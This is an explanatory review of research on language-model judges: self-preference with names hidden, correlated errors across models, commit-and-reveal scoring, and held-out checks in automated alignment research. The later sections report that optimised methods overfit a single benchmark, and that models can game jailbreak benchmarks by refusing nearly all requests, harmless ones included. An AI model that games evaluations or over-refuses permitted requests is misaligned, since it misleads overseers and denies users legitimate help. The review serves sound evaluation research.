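Both judges in each comparison saw the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality cannot by itself produce a positive score. But the score doesn't show which judge was right. To test that, the researchers had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring that model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other. Changing the prompt and paraphrasing did not help. Adjusting the judge's verdicts using a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

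If a judge favoured the old and new versions of an assistant equally, the bias would cancel out when the two were compared. The danger is greater when only the new version learned from the judge's answers, or when the developer compares its assistant with a competitor's. Developers often cannot check for this because most companies don't disclose their training data.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

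Using a judge from another company is a useful precaution only if that judge makes different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 350 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

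Other things being equal, two models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face set and 2.2 points on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often. In the researchers' regression, two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to 74% of the questions they both missed, about 13 points more than two average models would. The increase on the Hugging Face set was 5 points. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore removes only part of the overlap, and choosing a more accurate judge may increase it.

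Public information may not reveal which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so either would have been nearly useless for catching the other's mistakes. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that linked the two models.

Using a judge's answers as the key can inflate the score of a system that makes the same mistakes. Suppose the judge answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and the system under test answers 700 correctly. Both are right on 650 questions and both are wrong on 150. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of those 150, the system scores 650 + 50 = 700, which matches its true number of correct answers. If they agree on 60% of them, it scores 740. If tuning then makes the system repeat the judge's mistakes on all 150 and changes nothing else, its score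 rises to 800, although it still answers only 700 questions correctly.

Mistakes in the key can also lower a good system's score, as with Foody's classifier. When Kim and colleagues used models' answers as keys in this way, judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connect similarity with a judge's verdicts more directly. Their measure, CAPA, compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected if the models were independent:

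κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed probability that the two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the probability for independent models of the same accuracy. Two models that each get 70% of four-option questions right should agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52% of them. If they agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

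Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The scores a judge gave the models correlated with their similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Much of this reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

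They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They do not claim that similarity makes judges lenient. To show that, someone would have to make a model less like its judge without making it worse.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong labels

Two models can agree on a "wrong" answer without sharing any bias. The question may be ambiguous, one of the wrong options may be nearly right, or the key may be wrong. Wrong keys can also make more accurate models look more similar. Suppose that 5% of four-option questions have the wrong key and that two models err independently. When both are marked wrong, they will give the same answer about 35% of the time if each is truly right on 50% of the questions, 43% if each is right on 70%, and 78% if each is right on 90%. At 90%, most of their apparent joint errors are correct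 answers. CAPA would also rise, from about 0.02 at 50% accuracy to 0.28 at 90%.

Kim and colleagues' measure does not account for differences in how hard questions are or how close wrong answers are to correct, though they acknowledge both. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains their trend, though this does not directly test the answer keys. Their trend also includes models that got only about half of the questions right, and wrong keys have little effect at that level of accuracy. Kuai and colleagues compared models on tasks of equal difficulty and also found dependence. So wrong keys may well exaggerate the similarity of the most accurate models, but they probably don't account for all of it.

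The objection is weaker against the studies of self-bias. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model under test produced the incorrect answer keys, and the researchers measured their effect by comparison with human keys. Ambiguity gives the preferences of Li and colleagues' judges more influence, but it doesn't explain why each judge favours its own student model. Translation also lacks a single right answer, and Xu and colleagues have no human judgements to separate justified preferences from biased ones.

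#### Judges of a different design

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same 5,003 human-labeled items from seven benchmarks. The language models reason before they answer and the decision models don't, so one might expect the two kinds to make different mistakes.

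The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items with graded scales, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts on these items. Judges that are all a little too strict would often agree anyway, so the researchers also counted how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. Those rates predicted that only 50.3% of the verdicts would repeat Jev's answer. For the Decider's confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with a predicted 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often as the cheaper ones.

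Disagreement among the human raters could explain many of these repeats. In the sets with several raters, they had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch report those items separately and point out that disagreement cannot explain the repeats on the other ten, but ten items is a small sample. Rounding also affected the results for a set of learners' essays, where nearly half of the labels fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. On average, the Decider was 0.46 levels too strict by those labels but almost exactly right by labels rounded down.

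The judges also used rubrics that the researchers had rewritten, while the human raters followed each benchmark's own instructions, so the raters may have applied conventions that were missing from the judges' rubrics. If the developer wants answers judged by those conventions, the judges still share an error, whatever its cause. When a label falls between two levels, though, the judges may not have been wrong.

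Overlapping errors limit what a second judge can add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades, in which a decision model keeps its confident verdicts and passes the other items to a language model. A cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model's confident verdicts are right on some items the language model would get wrong. With the inexpensive language models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the labels to choose the confidence threshold. Cascades often cut the language model's cost by more than half, however.

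The exception was the learners' essays, where the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than the baseline predicted. On these essays, one version of the Decider matched the human label 51.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% for a typical rater. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot explain this result. Elsewhere, the Decider's similarity to the other judges may come partly from its training. Its released code uses an OpenAI model, closely related to one of the three judges, to label some of the training data. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

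## What blinding the judge removes and what it leaves

A second judge often repeats the first one's mistakes, so a developer may try to control what the judges know as well as which judges to use. Researchers call many such evaluations "blind", but the word means little unless they state who lacks which information. The customer-service company hid authorship from its graders, but the people who analysed the results may have known which assistant was which, and nobody considered what the question writers knew about the judge.

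| Who lacks the information | What they don't know | An error this removes | An error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Who wrote each answer | Marking an answer up or down for its author's reputation | Preferring a style, including the judge's own |
| The judge | The experimental condition, such as which answers come from the changed system | Expecting the change to help and scoring accordingly | Rewarding a side effect of the change, such as length |
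| The benchmark's author | What the in-loop metric rewards | Writing questions to suit the metric | Having the same taste as the metric by coincidence |
| The analyst | Which result favours which system | Choosing exclusions or statistics that help a preferred system | Any bias already in the scores |

When one system wrote every answer, hiding the author is different from hiding the condition. If a company tests a new prompt for its assistant, the graders can know that the assistant wrote every answer, as long as they don't know which answers came from the new prompt. But if the new prompt adds a hundred words to each answer, an attentive grader will soon be able to tell which answers came from it, and a grader who likes long answers will favour the new prompt without trying to.

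A benchmark author who has never heard of the metric can't tailor questions to it but may still share its bias, as the customer-service company's question writers did.

An analyst who receives results labelled X and Y can't drop awkward questions to help the new assistant. But even with the labels hidden, the company could have chosen to report benchmark A because it agreed with the metric, since the analyst can see that agreement without knowing which assistant is which.

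### Self-preference with the names hidden

Researchers have measured how much self-preference model judges still show when the author's name is hidden. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. All eight answered 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to an online platform, then judged the answers.

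For each question, a judge saw the eight answers together, in random order and without names, and was told not to work out which model had written them. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. It also ranked the answers from 1 (best) to 8, with no ties.

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank that an answer receives from the model that wrote it with the rank it receives from the other seven. If r_kqj is the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer to question q, the bias is

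D_jq = (1/7) Σ_{k≠j} r_kqj − r_jqj.

If the seven other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias score is +2. All eight judges rank the same text, so writing good answers doesn't by itself raise a model's bias score.

On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. All eight judges favoured their own answers. The average ranks below are calculated from the share of competing answers that each judge ranked lower than its own. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answer above 89.5% of its seven competitors' answers, which gives its own answer an average rank of 8 − 7 × 0.895 = 1.7.

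| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

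The ranks from 1 to 8 average 4.5, so if all eight judges had followed the same correct order, the ranks they gave their own answers would also have averaged 4.5, whatever that order was. They averaged 3.4, so the judges can't all have been right. The difference between these averages accounts for about 1.07 of the 1.22 positions. The remaining 0.15 arises because outside judges who rank their own answers higher push the others down.

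The figures are less reliable for comparing one judge with another. Outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0, so its bias could hardly have exceeded 1, and it measured 0.97. It may also have been right to rank itself first, as the other judges often did. Ansari and colleagues argue that the size of the bias depends on the judge rather than on the quality of its answers. The best support for this is that outside judges ranked both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4.7, but Sol moved its own answers up about three places and Gemini less than one.

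GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but it still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition because it scored the other models even more strictly. A developer who checked only whether judges give themselves high raw scores would have missed Terra's preference for its own answers.

The order of the answers did not cause the bias. It was about the same, at 1.26 positions, when the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without the five criteria. It was smaller in 200 simulated consultations between one model acting as the physician and another as the patient, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. But each family's figure includes judges ranking their own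 answers, so it doesn't show that a model favours another model from its family.

### Why the measure misses a common bias

The comparison that removes differences in quality also removes any error common to all eight judges. Suppose the rank an answer receives has three parts,

r_kqj = t_qj + c_qj + e_kqj,

where t is the rank the answer deserves, c is an error that every judge makes about it, and e is the part specific to judge k. Neither t nor c depends on the judge, so both cancel when one judge's rank is subtracted from the average of the others:

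D_jq = (1/7) Σ_{k≠j} e_kqj − e_jqj.

If a confident answer recommends the wrong dose and all eight judges place it two positions too high, its Answer Rank Bias doesn't change. Every judge could have a bias of zero even if all of them ranked the answers badly.

A preference for length could be one such shared error. When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote it. Ansari and colleagues don't know whether the longer answers contained useful detail or only more words. If the judges share a preference for length, the 1.22-position figure excludes it and so understates the total bias in the rankings.

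An outside measure of quality could separate t from c. The researchers published these results before completing their blinded physician review, so the rankings show only how the judges differ from one another. Without that review, the researchers also can't rule out that a judge sometimes preferred its own answer because that answer was clinically better.

### What changes when the judge sees the names

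Ansari and colleagues repeated the judging on 200 of the questions with the author's name beside every answer. On those questions, the judges' average bias toward their own answers was 1.240 positions with the names hidden, and showing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.094 positions (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148). After a correction for testing eight judges separately, only Claude Opus 5's reduction was statistically significant.

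The researchers describe hiding names as an obvious safeguard that "addresses very little of the effect". In their results, self-preference was actually slightly stronger with the names hidden. They ran each arrangement only once, so this small difference might not reappear if the judges ranked the answers again. The much larger bias present in both arrangements is harder to attribute to chance.

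A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them. Wataoka and others, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that model judges give higher ratings than people do to text with low perplexity, which is text a model can easily predict. A model's own answers are usually predictable to it, and they reflect its own tendencies in selecting and arranging facts. Li and colleagues' judges likewise favoured answers from student models they had trained, although they could not reliably identify which answers came from those students.

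Names did appear to shift scores in a smaller experiment in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026). Three models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven model judges scored the stored answers twice, once anonymously and once with the name of the model that wrote them. No judge scored its own answers, which left 18 pairs of judge and answering model.

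On the political and preference questions, showing the name raised the average score in ten pairs and lowered it in eight. Two of these changes were statistically significant at the 5% level: Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT-OSS 120B's answers 0.94 points more, and GPT-OSS gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers 2.93 points more. On the factual questions, only one pair showed a significant change. Pardasani and Singh conclude that names matter most on politically sensitive topics, and they report larger shifts on narrower sets of questions. But they ran 36 tests across the two halves of the benchmark, and chance alone would produce about two significant results. Even the smallest p-value, 0.004, would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The researchers call the experiment a pilot, and its results are best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

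Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) collected far more judgements in *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored every answer from 1 to 10. They scored the answers three times: in random order with names shown, in random order with names hidden, and in a fixed order with names hidden. Each round produced 55,440 scores, excluding the scores models gave themselves. Across the two random-order rounds, showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

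| | Ansari and colleagues | Pardasani and Singh | Margalit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Questions in the comparison of names | 200 clinical | 58 factual, political and preference | 420 written by the models |
| Judgement | Rank among eight answers | Score | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Judge's own answers | Included, and compared with outside judges' rankings | Excluded | Excluded from the comparison of names |
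| What showing names could change | How much judges favour themselves | The score another model's answer receives | The average score a model receives from its peers |
| Result | Self-preference fell by 0.094 positions | Scores rose in some pairs and fell in others | Scores rose for some models and fell for others |

These results are compatible because a name can both tell a judge which answer is its own and bring a reputation with it. Suppose the name Claude Opus 5 moved that model's answers up half a place with every judge, including Opus itself. The outside judges' average and Opus's own ranking would change equally, so Answer Rank Bias would stay the same. Pardasani and Singh's comparison could detect the change, but it can't show whether a judge favours itself more after seeing its own name, because it leaves out the judge's own answers.

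So names may affect how judges treat other models while having little effect on self-preference. The experiments also used different models, questions and scales, and none tested this explanation directly. Margalit and colleagues had the scores needed to test both effects on the same questions, but report the gap between self-scores and peer scores only for judging with names hidden. Most models scored themselves higher than their peers did, though for several the gap was close to zero or negative. The gap also includes differences in strictness, since a lenient judge gives every model high scores, including itself.

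Margalit and colleagues leave self-scores out of their ranking, and their results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, support this choice. With names hidden, the twelve models' scores correlated with their true accuracy at 0.904 when peers did the scoring and at 0.538 when the models scored themselves. Excluding self-scores can therefore help where hiding names does not.

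The peers' agreement with an answer key on TruthfulQA doesn't show that they were equally reliable on the questions they wrote themselves. For 540 answers to those questions, the correlation between peer scores and one human reviewer's ratings was 0.520. The two correlations are not directly comparable, since one is across whole models and the other is across individual answers. The reviewer was also one of the researchers. The models' agreement with one another, an average correlation of 0.609, doesn't establish their reliability either. Margalit and colleagues warn that judges may agree because they share preferences or errors.

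The order of the answers can still bias a judge who can't see the names. In the fixed-order round, the model shown first scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was random. The same model was always first, so the difference may partly reflect something about that model, but randomising the order takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

### Redacting an agent's work

An agent's work can reveal which model produced it in more places than a single answer can. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, their company's research assistant for scientists. Each model could search the web, write code and save files. Three model judges read each model's final answer and a record of its actions, opened the files, and scored the work from 0 to 10. A score of 8 meant a scientist in the field would accept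 the work with minor edits.

The researchers replaced folder names with coded identifiers and deleted the names of models and companies from anything the agents had written. They also withheld the cost per token, since a price can identify the company. They kept the record of each model's actions. Claude Opus 5 checked its work about 24 times in an average run, while Gemma 4 31B did so less than once. Habits like these could help a judge recognise a model, but they are also part of the performance being judged, so hiding them would make the judging worse.

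Brueckner and colleagues therefore measured the self-preference that remained. Two of their judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models under test. For each of these judges, they calculated

SP = (own score − score for other models) − (peers' score for the judge − peers' score for other models).

The first bracket is the gap between a judge's average score for its own work and its average for the other models. The second is the same gap in the other two judges' scores. Sol gave its own work 7.90 on average and the other eight models about 5.05, a gap of 2.85. The other two judges gave Sol about 8.11 and the rest about 6.09, a gap of 2.02. Sol's self-preference was the difference between the two gaps, +0.83. Grok's was only +0.11.

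As in Terra's case, Sol's raw scores hide the bias, because Sol scored its own work slightly lower than the other judges did. It was simply much harsher with everyone else, and with one rival above all:

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Average of all three | 8.04 | 7.61 |

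Sol ranks first when all three judges' verdicts are averaged, but Opus ranks first when Sol's verdicts are left out. Brueckner and colleagues treat the top of the table as unresolved and say the neutral judges' ranking is preferable where the two rankings conflict. Blinding the analyst would also help with this kind of choice, because someone who had to choose the panel before seeing which model it favoured could not choose it to help a particular company. Blinding would not show which panel was right, however.

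Sol may also have been right about Opus. No person scored any of the runs, so the benchmark can't settle the disagreement. Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of the nine models, while both other judges placed it fourth, and Brueckner and colleagues can't tell whether Sol recognised the family or judged the work differently. They also never showed the judges the names, so their figures measure the bias left after redaction but not how much the redaction removed. Sol's result fits the clinical experiment, where, with the names hidden, it had the largest self-preference of the eight judges.

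### Fixing scores before disclosing names

Readers usually have to take a developer's word that the judges scored the answers before anyone told them who had written each one. Pardasani and Singh propose to replace that trust with a method called commit-and-reveal:

1. The judge receives an answer without its author's name, chooses a score and generates a secret random value, called a salt.
2. The judge combines the score and the salt and puts them through a hash function, which produces a code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. It records the code on a blockchain, a public ledger whose entries are very hard to alter.
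3. After the ledger confirms the entry, the model that wrote the answer discloses its identity.
4. The judge publishes the score and the salt.
5. A program on the ledger hashes them again and accepts the score only if the result matches the recorded code.

The salt keeps the score secret until the last steps. Without it, anyone could hash all ten possible scores on a ten-point scale and see which one matched. The hash function keeps the judge from changing the score later. To raise a 6 to an 8 after seeing the name, the judge would need a new salt that produced the old code when combined with 8, and finding one is not feasible.

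A matching code proves that the judge fixed its score before the protocol disclosed the author's name. The judge might still have known who the author was, because someone could have passed on the name by another route. Pardasani and Singh also acknowledge that a judge could infer the author from the style of the answer. The protocol has to allow only one commitment for each judge and answer. Otherwise an operator could record several scores and later reveal the most convenient one.

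A match also doesn't show that the score is right, because a biased judge can follow every step honestly. If all eight judges in the clinical experiment had committed their rankings before seeing any names, they would still have placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did. Commit-and-reveal solves a problem of trust between the people who run an evaluation and the people who read about it, which matters when companies publish results about their own products.

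### Method-blind evaluation

Research on replacing human evaluators with simulated ones includes a formal version of blinding. A company can compare ways of writing advertisements in a field experiment with real users, but this is slow and expensive. It can instead give a language model descriptions of people, called personas, and ask it to respond as each of them would. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, asks when this replacement is equivalent to only changing the population, like moving the experiment from New York to Jakarta.

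In Kang's model, a method is any procedure that produces submissions, such as a program that writes advertisements and revises them in response to scores. The method submits an advertisement w, a panel of people or personas responds to it, and the benchmark combines their responses into one result, o. Kang sets two conditions:

- **Aggregate-only observation:** the method sees the combined result but not the individual responses or who gave them.
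- **Method-blind evaluation:** the probabilities of the possible results depend only on what the method submitted.

In symbols, the second condition requires a single function Q such that, for every method, every round t and every set A of possible results,

P(o_t ∈ A | the earlier history, w_t) = Q(A | w_t).

The same advertisement must have the same chance of receiving each score regardless of who submitted it, how they produced it, or what they submitted before. A benchmark breaks this condition if it gives higher scores to work labelled as human, or if its judge model changes halfway through the comparison.

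An example based on Kang's shows why the first condition matters. Suppose a panel has two members who vote yes or no, and the benchmark reports only whether they disagreed. In one benchmark each member votes yes 10% of the time, and in another 90% of the time. The chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% in both, so a method that receives only the result can't distinguish the benchmarks. If it also receives the votes, it can distinguish them and adapt its next submission.

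Kang proves that, for the method, replacing people with personas is "just panel change" if and only if both conditions hold. A developer can then run the same optimiser on either benchmark, because each takes a submission and returns a result from a fixed set of probabilities, Q_hum for people and Q_pers for personas. The developer can also compare methods on the persona benchmark knowing that none gains from its name. Kang concedes that the theorem looks almost tautological, since his definition of a panel change already requires results to depend only on the submission. He argues it is still useful because it turns an abstract requirement into two conditions that people can check.

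In Kang's view, a benchmark's designers must enforce method-blindness or at least audit it. Method-blindness is most realistic when the benchmark records behaviour such as clicks, because users are rarely told which method produced what they see. It is less certain when people give explicit ratings, and Kang cites evidence that people rate the same advice differently when it is labelled as coming from an AI. Pardasani and Singh's experiment amounts to a small audit of method-blindness. If adding a name changes the probabilities of the scores for an identical answer, the evaluation with names is not method-blind.

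Meeting both conditions doesn't make the persona judge valid in the ordinary sense of measuring what it should. The theorem doesn't require Q_pers to resemble Q_hum, and Kang says matching results are neither necessary nor expected. A program that scored each advertisement by its word count would meet both conditions. When Kang calls a benchmark valid, he means only that it presents methods with the right kind of interface. Even his comparison with Jakarta gives little assurance to a company that sells in New York, because an advertisement that works in one city may fail in the other.

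A method-blind judge can also show self-preference, as long as it is responding to the text itself. Kang notes that a judge may mark down an answer containing the phrase "as an AI language model" and still be method-blind, since the phrase is part of the submission. By the same reasoning, a judge that rewards its own phrasing is method-blind because it treats identical texts the same way.

Kang deals separately with whether a persona benchmark is precise enough to be useful. In his simplest case, two advertisements have average persona scores that differ by Δ, and individual responses have a standard deviation of σ. The number of independent persona responses needed to keep the chance of ranking the advertisements the wrong way round below δ is at most

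L = (2/κ) ln(1/δ), where κ = Δ²/(2σ²).

If the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, κ is 0.02, and about 300 responses to each advertisement keep the chance of error below 5%. But an error here means a ranking that contradicts the personas' average opinion. If the language model behind them overrates long advertisements, that preference becomes part of the average the formula treats as correct, and more responses won't remove it.

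## Held-out checks in automated research and self-improving agents

AI agents can run hundreds of experiments in a couple of days, more than their supervisors could check by hand. So the supervisors rely on one score to guide the agents and a held-out benchmark to show whether the improvement is real. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten ways a model can misbehave despite its developers' intentions, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Chen did the work as a fellow at Anthropic, where Kirchner works, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

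### Ten failures and ten held-out benchmarks

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their task was to find a way of training a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so that it misbehaved less. Each attempt followed the same steps:

1. The agent reads a shared survey of earlier methods and the results so far, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results.
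3. Another instance of Opus 4.8 checks the agent's program against the rules.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to read.

The agents receive scores but never see the test questions. The rules forbid training on benchmark data or on answers written by Opus 4.8 or any larger model. Most methods therefore trained the small model on its own filtered answers, filled-in templates, and public datasets.

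Three to five benchmarks supply the score for each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so one weak result pulls it down sharply. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 42% but the geometric mean is 26%. If the score on any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero.

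The agents raised this score for all ten failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the study's first version, reports that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The researchers then ran the top-ranked method for each failure on a held-out benchmark, and it beat the untrained model in all ten cases.

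If held-out scores were as likely to fall as to rise, ten improvements out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times, so chance is a poor explanation. But a bias shared by the optimised and held-out benchmarks could also produce ten improvements.

The agents were well isolated from the held-out data, which belonged to a separate user account that their own account had no permission to read. They also never received the held-out scores. According to an appendix, their instructions mentioned a hidden benchmark but did not name it. However, the hidden benchmarks drew on public datasets, and the agents could search the web. Opus 4.8 may also have learned about some of them in training. Hiding the files could not remove that knowledge, although the ban on benchmark data limited how the agents could use it.

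In a separate check for side effects, the evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following precise instructions. These tests had only 200 or 300 questions each, so a method usually failed only if a score dropped by more than 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but all ten passed. The abstract of the study's first version stated that the methods preserved general capability. The current version says "largely preserving", which fits the results better.

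### When the held-out benchmark chose the method

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the methods worked on larger models and in open-ended conversations. For these two tests, they chose the leading method for each failure that scored highest on the held-out benchmark. They point out that this made the benchmark "a validation set for that choice". Its results for the leading methods were still a fair test, because the researchers had ranked those methods without it.

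The effect of this choice is probably small. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If three methods were equally good and their random errors were independent, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. The inflation would be smaller if the methods tended to fail on the same questions, which is likely.

The larger-model test is harder to interpret because it reused the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which shows that the methods were not limited to one small model. However, any bias in the benchmark's questions or grading would also have affected this test. The open-ended conversations are the better independent test because nobody used them to choose a method.

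The comparison with human researchers had no similar safeguard and used the benchmarks that had guided the agents. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the failures, but they received no scores and could not revise their ideas. The best agent method beat the best human idea on each failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 agent methods biases the result upwards, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

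### What happened with only one benchmark

Scoring several benchmarks at once made a large difference. In an experiment on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, a team of agents optimised only for the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that had not guided the search. The negative figure means that the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

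A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not optimised, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

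In both experiments, the other benchmarks exposed the problem because they did not reward the same shortcut. Scoring several benchmarks during the search should therefore discourage tricks that work on only one, but it cannot discourage a trick that works on all of them. The jailbreak experiment also included a trick of that kind.

A model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, well below the required minimum of 58%.

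StrongREJECT was also the held-out benchmark for jailbreaks in the main study, where HarmBench was one of the optimised benchmarks. Both reward refusal, so if a model learned to refuse everything, its gains on HarmBench would also appear on StrongREJECT. Only a test with harmless requests could show that the model refuses those too.

### Who chose the tests and who graded them

Chen and colleagues chose both the optimised and the held-out benchmarks. They required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the optimised ones but with different material. This makes the result easier to interpret, because a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies because it has been told to, and a method that fixes one need not fix the other. It also means that if the researchers had misunderstood what counts as deception, both sets of benchmarks would probably contain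 the mistake.

The amount of overlap differs from one failure to another:

| Failure | Optimised benchmarks | Held-out benchmark | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI | One source for part of the score and all of the check |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on European data-protection law | One source for part of the score and all of the check |
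| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | One researcher, Philippe Laban, co-wrote the papers behind LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | Different attacks and graders, but HarmBench and StrongREJECT both reward refusal |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | Little besides the failure itself; InjecAgent tests agents that use tools |

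The prompt-injection check is therefore better evidence than the power-seeking check. Testing on new MACHIAVELLI games can show that a model has not merely learned the old ones, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake in how MACHIAVELLI defines or labels power seeking.

Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were correct, that the benchmark elicited the intended behaviour, and that it ran quickly enough. This would catch gross errors, but if 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 28% of the time. The researchers also required each benchmark to differ from other benchmarks for the same failure in at least one of subject, data source, scorer or form of interaction, so two accepted benchmarks could still share a scorer.

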